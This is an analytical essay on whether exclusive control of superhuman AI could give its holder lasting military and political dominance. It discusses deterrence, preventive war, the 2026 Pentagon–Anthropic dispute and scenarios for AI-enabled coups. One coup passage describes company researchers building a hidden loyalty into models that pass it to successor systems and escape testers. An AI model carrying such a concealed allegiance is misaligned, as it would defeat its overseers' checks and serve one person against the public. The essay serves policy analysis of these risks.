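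Engineers normally find such faults by testing. They need about 600 successful tests in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a system works at least 99.5 per cent of the time. The holder could test the layers separately, and would need only about 41 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that one layer works at least 93 per cent of the time. But separate tests can't show that the layers would fail independently, and they rely on guesses about the rival's decoys. The holder also can't rehearse against the rival's real submarines and command network, because a rehearsal would look like the start of a war.

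Superhuman AI could run far better simulations than planners have now, and it might estimate its own chance of error more accurately than any general could. It would still depend on data about the rival's forces that the rival hides or falsifies. Lalwani asks how a president would react if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A leader whose AI had been right about everything for years would probably trust it more than today's president would, but none of its earlier successes would have been quite like locating a rival's entire nuclear arsenal.

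Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, because it would require so many demanding conditions to hold at once. They report that Coates, in a paper still forthcoming in February 2026, concludes that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to bring a decisive advantage. Coates defines that advantage as the ability to get one's way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The sole holder of powerful AI could fall short of this standard and still be able to win a nuclear war with losses it was willing to accept.

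Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument relies on rivals having time to respond to each new threat, and they accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. Even then, they expect politics and bureaucracy to slow the holder, since armed forces rarely adopt a technology as fast as it develops. That seems right for most governments, though a leader who let AI run the military staff would face less of this delay.

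### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it gave the United States much less power than one might expect.

The American nuclear monopoly gave only a limited military advantage. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Teams had to assemble each one by hand, and few aircraft could carry them. The Soviet army might also have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

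American leaders sought far less than domination. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more cooperative, but they conceded almost nothing when he met them in London in September 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs eventually as part of the plan, but the Soviet Union refused. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied the city by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, but it did not prevent communist governments from taking power across eastern Europe.

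Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back for political reasons. In this account, they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want another war or a reputation as the aggressor. A shortage of bombs could also explain the restraint. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* extends the period of American superiority into the mid-1950s, which helps to separate the two explanations. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and few Soviet bombers could have reached it, but it still didn't attack. Politics and morality therefore seem to have mattered even when weapons were plentiful.

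American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The United States discovered the test from radioactive particles in air samples. A rival's breakthrough in AI would leave no such trace, so a country or company with exclusive access to superhuman AI might not know that its monopoly had ended.

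The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly understates what a holder of superhuman AI could do. The bomb could only destroy things, while AI might also help its holder build more weapons, find targets and plan a campaign. But the comparison overstates how safe the holder would be from retaliation, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, whereas the holder's main rivals already have them. The restraint of one democracy just after a world war is also little reason to expect restraint from someone who sought superhuman AI in order to rule.

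### Winning without disarming anyone

A holder could try to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless without destroying them, for example by building a missile shield strong enough to work without a first strike. The holder could build it openly and without starting a war. But the shield would have to stop all 200 warheads instead of the 20 that a strike might leave. With interceptors that hit 55 per cent of the time, the holder would need seven for each warhead, or 1,400, before counting decoys. The rival could see the shield being built and would have strong reason to add missiles or act before it was finished.

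A holder could also avoid nuclear retaliation by demanding only things that aren't worth a nuclear war. Winter-Levy describes disputes between nuclear powers as contests of nerves, in which the side that cares more and will run a greater risk wins, even if it is weaker. A holder could exploit this by asking for a little at a time. If a rival gave up 3 per cent of what it valued every year, it would have about 54 per cent left after 20 years, although no single demand would have justified retaliation. To prevent this, the rival has to announce a limit early and convince the holder that it will fight over even a small step beyond it.

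Such pressure has a poor record on matters of survival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic strength of North Korea. Neither advantage has let the stronger side control decisions that Russian or North Korean leaders consider vital. According to Winter-Levy, sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear powers have also had very mixed results.

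Economic strength may work better over a longer period. Pruet and colleagues note that general technologies and long-run economic growth have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One example is the marine chronometer, which let European navies find their longitude and reach countries that had been safe from them. Nuclear weapons also don't prevent economic decline. The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991. But its collapse had mostly internal causes, and the United States did not gain control of Russia, which kept the weapons.

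A holder that relied on wealth might therefore dominate every country without nuclear weapons and surround the rest with its allies and customers. The nuclear states would be poorer and less influential, but they could still refuse its orders. Many would-be rulers might accept such refusals, except on AI. To keep its position, the holder would have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from building comparable AI. Those rivals might consider such AI so important to their survival that they would risk nuclear war to get it.

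## What rivals can do before the lead becomes decisive

A rival that expects to be at the holder's mercy in two years still has its whole army and economy today, so it has good reason to resist early. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explained how this can lead to war. Two countries may fight even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, because the one about to become much stronger can't bind itself to a deal they make now.

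### Fight now or wait

Suppose a rival expects that fighting the leader now would give it 40 per cent of what is at stake, minus war losses equal to 20 per cent, leaving it with 20 per cent. If it waits until after the leader's breakthrough, it expects only 5 per cent. If it is certain the breakthrough is coming, it fights now.

Suppose a war would cost each side 20 per cent of what is at stake, leaving the leader with 40 per cent and the rival with 20. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave the rival between 20 and 60 per cent. The leader would willingly promise the rival a permanent 30 per cent, but the rival knows that the leader could cut this to 5 after the breakthrough. The leader could compensate the rival in advance, but only with what it has now. In Powell's account, bargaining fails when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the leader can offer today makes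 up for the rival's expected loss.

A rival that doubts the breakthrough will happen may wait rather than fight. If it thinks the breakthrough is only 30 per cent likely, and otherwise expects to keep its 40 per cent, waiting is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 40, or 29.5. Fighting is worth 20, so it waits. It would fight only if it put the chance of a breakthrough above about 57 per cent.

A rival also has more reason to wait if it can watch the leader. Suppose it thinks the breakthrough is 80 per cent likely. If it can't watch the leader, waiting is worth 12, so it attacks. If it has a 75 per cent chance of noticing the last stage in time to attack on the same terms, waiting is worth 21, so it waits. A leader that hides everything could therefore provoke the attack it hoped to avoid. Good intelligence only postpones the decision, though, because a rival that sees the breakthrough coming still has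 reason to attack then.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival may be able to stop an AI project without a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence, modeled on nuclear deterrence, that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this system, a state considering a bid for sole control of superhuman AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it wouldn't try.

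A rival would begin by spying on the project, then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' computers and power supply, and finally fire missiles at the buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already exposed to these threats, whether or not they have chosen to be. The researchers want governments to spell out these steps of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

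In the example, sabotage that reduced the rival's payoff by 5 percentage points would be better than war if it had more than a 57 per cent chance of preserving the rival's 40 per cent share, and better than doing nothing if that chance were above about 14 per cent. Both figures assume that the leader doesn't retaliate.

Data centres are vulnerable to attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. American agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure. Patell and Guest suggest that such access may already give China something like a kill switch for the electricity supply of important military data centres. But damaging a data centre is easier than stopping a project, because the leader can keep copies of its models in many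 places and move the work to other chips. The rival might gain a few months and then have to attack again, when the leader would be expecting it.

Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI improves continuously, and a bid for dominance may look much like a company training its next product. A rival that attacks early appears to have attacked without provocation. If it waits for proof, the leader's AI may by then defend networks well enough to stop cyberattacks, leaving the rival with only missile strikes.

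Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the proposal compelling but doesn't want great powers to enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. He prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They would have the United States prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks whatever course the technology takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. Such preparation would help a country facing a modest gap, but would do little for one facing the kind of gap that proponents of decisive advantage have in mind.

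### A race that provokes its own obstacles

People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually argue that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China knows this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both premises for the sake of argument and point out that they also give China a reason to attack. Racing would be safe from attack only if one of three things were true:

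- China hadn't grasped what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States could hide its progress.
- China thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. The race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

The United States loses some of its lead if Chinese spies steal its research, but keeping the research secret gives China more reason to use force. A leak might be large enough to reassure China and still leave the United States ahead.

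The argument also holds only if China believes it could keep an attack limited. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full nuclear retaliation would threaten China as much as losing the race would, but they think China might risk a cyberattack, conventional strikes or even a small nuclear strike. As evidence, they cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game probably overstates how readily governments would take such risks, because its players faced no real retaliation.

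They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to. Their payoff table appears to have two entries transposed. With those swapped, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

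The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on how bad it is to win alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would not race. If it got 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other did, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the same choice this way.

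Katzke and Futerman put a low value on winning because the winner might lose control of its AI, and because the people controlling the AI could overthrow their own democracy. A reliably obedient AI removes the first danger, and a leader who wants to rule would see the second as a benefit. For such a leader, the main remaining reason not to race is the risk of being attacked. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Obedient AI would remove misalignment but not misuse, so rivals would share fewer dangers.

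### Seeing the breakthrough coming

All of this depends on whether rivals could tell how close the leader was. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a superintelligence project could stay secret, because it would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity, specialised supplies and many researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

Satellites can show that a country is building data centres, but not what its software can do. Companies build similar facilities to serve ordinary customers, and automated research could suddenly accelerate on chips that had been running for years. A rival would need a source inside the project or access to its networks to notice this, and automation would leave fewer people who could leak information.

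The rival would also have to act quickly. If the leader's software efficiency doubled every 1.5 months, as in the earlier example, a rival that took three months to notice, decide and attack would face software four times as efficient as when it started. An attack on the data centres could still work, since the software needs hardware to run on, but the leader would have had three more months to prepare.

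A rival might also act on a false alarm. Suppose a breakthrough is under way in one year out of ten, and the rival's intelligence service raises the alarm in 90 per cent of those years and 20 per cent of the others. Only one alarm in three is then real. That is well below the 57 per cent at which the rival in the example should fight, so a careful government would ignore even a fairly good warning, though a frightened one might act on it, as the United States acted on false intelligence about Iraq in 2003.

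Experts disagree about when the danger would be greatest. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether it lies mostly in the ambiguous period before anyone has human-level AI or in the speed of the race itself. The example suggests that ambiguity can keep a calm rival below the threshold for war but make a fearful rival more likely to misread what it sees.

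### Why war probably wouldn't follow

Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse the politics of preventive war over advanced AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. Burdette and three co-authors reach a similar conclusion about AI and war more generally in an article that RAND summarises, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of published views on the likelihood of war, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

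History mostly supports the lower estimate. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. They decided against it, even though they knew roughly what China was building and China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union hinted at a similar attack in 1969 and also held back. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas a rival that attacked an American or Chinese AI project would be attacking a nuclear power.

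The main weakness of this evidence is that a single Chinese bomb did not threaten to end American independence. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might accept much greater risks. But it would have to be very confident that it would lose that ability, and much of the expert argument against a disarming strike gives it reason to doubt that.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive war is more likely to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. In the example, the leader expects 95 per cent of what is at stake after its breakthrough, but only 60 per cent if the rival catches up. Its new weapons might reduce its losses from attacking from 20 per cent of the stakes to 10. It would then gain by attacking even if the attack had only a one in three chance of preserving its monopoly. It would also know more about its own capabilities than any rival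 had known before the breakthrough. Fear of such an attack gives the rival another reason to act before the breakthrough.

### Embargoes, chips, coalitions and crash programmes

Most governments would first try something less dangerous, such as an embargo, which can hurt a leader that depends on imports. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in motors and many weapons. When it restricted exports in April 2025, some car makers had to stop production lines within two months, and the United States soon negotiated. But an embargo works slowly against software. If the leader's stock of chips normally doubles every year, cutting off all new chips for six months leaves it with about 71 per cent of the chips it would otherwise have had. A burst of research that made its software 16 times as efficient would easily outweigh that loss.

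Control of chip supplies has mostly helped the leading country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with help from allies that make chipmaking equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. If the United States were in the lead and its allies turned against it, the Netherlands could stop supplying and servicing lithography machines, and Taiwan could stop selling it the most advanced chips. China could cut off those chips only by blockading or invading Taiwan, which would deprive everyone of them and risk the war that an embargo is meant to avoid.

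Rivals could form a coalition and pool their resources. Two rivals with 30 per cent of the world's AI chips each would together have more than a leader with 40 per cent. They would also have to share their best models, agree on who controls them, and resist the leader's offers to defect. Coalitions have often taken longer to form than rivals would have before a research lead became decisive. France fought a series of European coalitions from 1792, but Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia did not all fight it at the same time until 1813.

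A rival can also try to catch up on its own by spending far more. If it is seven months behind and a crash programme makes its research 1.5 times as fast as the leader's, it gains half a month every month and catches up in 14 months. If the leader automates its research and doubles its speed before then, the rival starts falling half a month further behind every month. A crash programme therefore works best before the leader's research accelerates, which is also when the spending is hardest to justify.

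All four responses can alarm the leader, which may then speed up its project or strike first. They also work less well if rivals wait. In RAND's simulated races, for example, denying the leader resources worked much better early than late.

### Promising not to dominate

The leader can also try to remove the rival's reason to act. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made doing so easy. Reassuring them would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be very damaging even for the winner. Reassurance matters to private companies too, because a rival might not believe that a company was acting independently of its government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

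Two problems make such promises hard to believe. The power-shift problem is that superhuman AI would change what the leader can gain and what it has to fear. A fine equal to 5 per cent of the leader's output today would be only 0.05 per cent of its output if its economy grew a hundredfold. The type-shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. Voters may choose someone more aggressive, or the same people may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

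Governments usually make promises believable by attaching a cost to them. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | An aggressive leader will pay to avoid an attack |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The same |
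| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | The deposit may have to be enormous |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive leader would accept them as readily as a restrained one, since it has even more to gain from a peaceful wait. The other two can work by making domination unprofitable, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the running example, domination would raise the leader's share from 60 to 95 per cent, so the leader would have to risk losing something worth at least 35 per cent of everything at stake.

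Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They would stay useful to the United States and would never have to be returned, so there would be no safe moment for it to break its promise not to attack. The United States might try to capture the chips, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

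A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to remove the leader's option to dominate. The leader might build AI that can't design certain weapons, or that refuses to help attack other countries whatever its operators say. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable. Inspectors would also have to establish that no secret system existed, and that the permitted AI wouldn't help to build a successor without the restriction. Even with these restrictions, ordinary scientific research could produce dangerous weapons. The route to dominance also assumes an AI that always obeys its controllers, and such a system couldn't be relied on to refuse them.

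The same idea applies to weapons. An "active shield" would fire only after detecting an attack, but both sides would have an incentive to find ways to deceive it. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace needs to determine only its own location, which is easier than detecting an attack.

Domestic law could slow a first strike somewhat. American presidents have ordered limited attacks without approval from Congress, and a bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation only for combat operations expected to last more than a week. An AI-assisted first strike might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. Congress could close such gaps, but rivals might infer from new rules for AI-derived weapons that the weapons were coming.

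A rival is much easier to reassure if it is unsure that the leader will ever be able to dominate it. The rival in the example fights only if it thinks the leader is more than 57 per cent likely to dominate it. If it is sure that the leader will get superhuman AI and that this will make domination possible, the leader has to persuade it that the chance of aggression is below 57 per cent. If the rival gives each of those two steps an 80 per cent chance, it will wait even if it thinks a leader able to dominate it would be 89 per cent likely to do so. Where defeat would be ten times as bad as fighting, the two limits are 10 and 16 per cent, so a country that fears for its survival is still hard to reassure. If a rival expects to catch up eventually, the leader's promise not to dominate it has to hold only until then.

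Diplomacy alone can't supply this assurance, because governments can make promises they don't intend to keep. But regular talks give each side repeated evidence about the other's intentions, and a place to negotiate measures that demand more of them. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As of early October, the results were the channel and a plan for another exchange by November. The channel could help a government check a false alarm before acting on it, if it believed the answer. Neither the channel nor the talks would let one country inspect the other's data centres.

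## Company or government: who could turn the lead into lasting rule

Even if foreign rivals fail to stop the leading country, lasting rule still requires someone inside it to control both the AI and enough force to make people obey. In the United States, private companies build the best models, while the government commands the army.

| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and researchers | Has the best of both | Buys most of what it uses from companies |
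| Money | Sales and investors, both of which it can lose | Taxes and borrowing |
| Armed force | None | Army, police and intelligence services |
| Legal power | Only what its contracts and property rights give it | Can ban sales and declare emergencies, within limits that courts set |
| Chips and electricity | Buys them, but can't defend them | Can cut them off, but owns few AI chips |
| Secrecy | Can hide a model more easily than a factory | Can classify a whole programme |

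Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 financial year. The comparison leaves out military research, and much of the private money pays for products, but the companies are clearly ahead. They also understand their models better than regulators do, so a government might not notice a breakthrough. Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command in China, so the models and the army there would be under one authority from the start.

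Automating AI research would weaken a company's position against its government. If a government seized a laboratory today, the researchers could resign, and the government would struggle to develop the next model without them. Once AI did the research, the government would need only the weights, the chips and enough staff to keep the data centres running.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over military use of Claude tested how much power the American government and Anthropic had over each other. By Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous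 warfare. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and that Anthropic then asked the Pentagon about it.

On 27 February Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that officials had mostly kept for hostile or compromised suppliers. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

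*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, puts Anthropic's defence contract at no more than $200 million, while the company's annual revenue was running at $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. The ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic was far more dangerous, because Amazon and Google are military contractors and also supply it with computing power. A strict reading of the ban could have cut the company off from its chips.

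Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. A judge in California suspended the ban and one of the two legal designations on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued, and struck them down permanently on 27 August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights.

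An appeals court in Washington was much more deferential. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that in April the judges refused to suspend the second designation, after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore remove Anthropic's products from its own systems and contracts, but it can't stop its contractors from using Claude in their other work.

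In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

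The government could punish Anthropic more easily than it could do without its models. Segal notes that American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that by May the White House was moving towards welcoming the company back because its newest models were too powerful to ignore. But the Pentagon also had alternatives. It signed agreements with seven other companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A company with exclusive access to superhuman AI would have no such competitors, so it could bargain much harder than Anthropic did.

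Each side had a reasonable complaint about the other's power. Hegseth said that Anthropic's chief executive "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do". The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. That is a good argument against letting a company run an army. But the president may be the person the public most needs protection from, and a supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance makes it harder for him to crush his opponents.

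### Eighteen days in June

The government intervened most quickly over sales to the public. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department required it to restrict access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic then put the models back on sale.

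A government can therefore take a company's best products off the market within days, which would seriously threaten a holder that needed the income. It would matter much less to a holder that kept its AI to itself, since an order restricting foreigners' access doesn't stop American staff from using a model internally. If a laboratory had to apply such an order to its own foreign employees, fewer of its people would know what the model could do.

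The government's influence over early access is harder to establish. In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice it had previously left to Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approved companies' releases. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House described participation as "voluntary".

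Both accounts could be true. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just forced a competitor's models off the market. By September many companies wanted to join a "trusted partner" programme that gave its members early access. The title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that it was unclear how the programme worked. Whoever controls such a list can decide which organisations can find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do.

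These episodes suggest that a company and a government can restrain each other as long as they disagree. A partnership between them, or a government that had taken over the laboratory, would be more dangerous because it would have the models, the army and the legal power together, and would no longer need to persuade a supplier.

### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's central point is that even dictators have needed many people's cooperation. People have to fight, arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. In March 1920 troops supporting Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and drove out the German government. Senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, workers across the country went on strike, and he gave up within five days.

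Established dictators also depend on the people closest to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them.

AI that could do these jobs would remove a ruler's need for people's cooperation. A leader has to earn and keep a human soldier's loyalty, but a developer could build an AI soldier to obey one person. A ruler could also replace striking workers with AI and, later, the allies who had helped him take power. He wouldn't have to replace everyone at once. Kapp already had soldiers, so AI officials and workers might have been enough to save his coup.

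Some of these changes could happen before anyone planned a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a powerful enemy buys robots in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. A government might use AI to enforce laws it never had the staff to enforce before, and apply them mainly to its opponents. If it could fund itself with revenue from AI, it would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue.

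### Three ways to seize a state

The simplest route is to build up force in secret, which suits a company best because a government already has an army. In Forethought's version, a company automates its own work, earns or raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. Until now, a private army has needed so many people that somebody would have noticed and reported it. AI removes the need for most of those people, but the factories would still be visible and would take years to build. The government could act against them long before the company could match its army.

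Another route is to take control of forces that the state has already automated. The head of state may be able to do this just by giving orders, if the weapons are built to obey him even when his orders are illegal. The head of an AI company might do it by having AI researchers build secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually to the systems that design and operate weapons. Testers might not find it, especially if the company's AI was much better than theirs. A third possibility, which would suit an outsider, is to hack the automated forces.

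The last route is to use AI for political strategy, which may require no weapons. A head of state could use it to win large majorities, find gaps in the constitution and remove checks on his power one at a time, until he could dissolve the legislature without much resistance. Military officers might use it to convince everyone that their coup had already succeeded. Coups have often succeeded without AI, and Forethought notes that there were more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010.

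A president would have the easiest start because he already has legal authority over the army and the civil service, and each step toward lasting rule can look like ordinary politics. The evidence on persuasion doesn't suggest that AI could persuade a country to accept dictatorship, since most of the effect on people's opinions fades within months. Advice on which official to replace or which court case to delay might be more useful to him than millions of conversations with voters.

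### Rival projects, soldiers, leaks and courts

Competition between AI projects is one obstacle to lasting rule. If several companies have similar systems, as several did in spring 2026, each can help detect and resist another's attempt to seize power. But competition protects the public less well from a president than from a company, because a president could be a customer of all the companies at once or merge them in the name of national security.

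Armies also automate slowly, and Anthropic said in February that frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A plotter would have to wait for models that were. Forethought argues that superhuman AI researchers could speed up military technology so much that armies would feel forced to keep up, and that a plotter would need to control only part of the army. Both arguments depend on human soldiers not intervening, and they might intervene if the attackers are visibly machines.

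Leaks are a serious danger to any plot that needs many people. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it each month. A plot involving 50 people would have about one chance in 400 of staying secret for six months, while one involving three people would have about a 70 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show why automation matters so much here, because AI staff could do the work of the other 47 people.

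Courts have sometimes stopped presidents even during wars. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized US steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills. In 2026 a court in California stopped the broadest part of the campaign against Anthropic, but the final ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement. If software efficiency doubled every 1.5 months, as in the earlier example, a holder's software would become 16 times as efficient in those six months. The judge's early order came much sooner, and a court that suspects abuse can suspend a policy while it considers the case.

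Court orders and election results also work only if people obey them. The president can't change the dates of American elections, and thousands of state and local officials run the voting, so a president would have to corrupt or replace many people to control the result. He would need far fewer people if AI systems loyal to him counted the votes and did the policing.

### What would make such rule last

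To rule for centuries, a dictator would have to remove nearly everything that brings dictatorships down. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for about 14 years. Reducing the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent would extend that to almost 700 years.

AI could suppress opposition at home. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, and the regime still fell. On 9 October that year, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces held back. An AI police force would fire if ordered to, and it could also watch people far more closely. With the equivalent of 500 million workers, the middle of Forethought's range, the holder could give every American a full-time observer, though this would use about two thirds of its AI.

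AI could also prevent a succession crisis. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose a king to continue his system, but within three years of Franco's death in 1975 the king had helped turn the country into a democracy. An AI enforcer could keep the same goals indefinitely. Its owner can make identical copies of the model and use a digital fingerprint to check later whether anyone has altered it. Forethought recommends this check to protect models from plotters, but a dictator could also use it to keep reformers from changing his AI police.

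Old instructions do not always fit new circumstances, though. Forethought warns that developers will struggle to write rules for AI that cover every case, and a dead ruler's wishes would have the same problem. If he had forbidden the provinces to become independent, it might be unclear whether that applied to a colony on Mars. Whoever had the authority to interpret his wishes would gain some of his power, and people or AI systems with different interpretations might come into conflict.

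The regime would also have to be safe from other countries. A surviving rival could shelter exiles, steal or disable the regime's AI, or go to war. Competition would also force the regime to keep replacing its AI systems, and each replacement would give somebody a chance to change whom the AI obeyed. Because nuclear powers would be hard to disarm, permanent rule over the world is much less likely than long-lasting rule over one country. But Forethought thinks a successful coup in the country that leads in AI could let the plotters go on to dominate the rest of the world.

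Such a regime could still fall from inside. If three people shared control, each would have reason to fear the other two. Until robots could maintain the whole economy, the regime would need human engineers, who could strike or commit sabotage. A police force of identical AI systems might share a flaw that disabled them all at once, which rarely happens to a human force. The ruler might also decide to give up power, although people who seize it seldom do.

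### Safeguards and their price

The measures that people have proposed block different parts of these routes.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Using AI soldiers, officials or hackers for a coup | The AI refuses some legitimate orders, and buyers may go elsewhere |
| Access for several independent bodies | One person having tools or advice that nobody else has | More people could leak or misuse the model |
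| Several suppliers of military and government AI | One company controlling or disabling everything | Duplicated work and some weaker systems |
| Disclosure of internal capabilities | A hidden lead | Clues for competitors and foreign rivals |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Secret misuse by executives | Slower work, and more people who know secrets |

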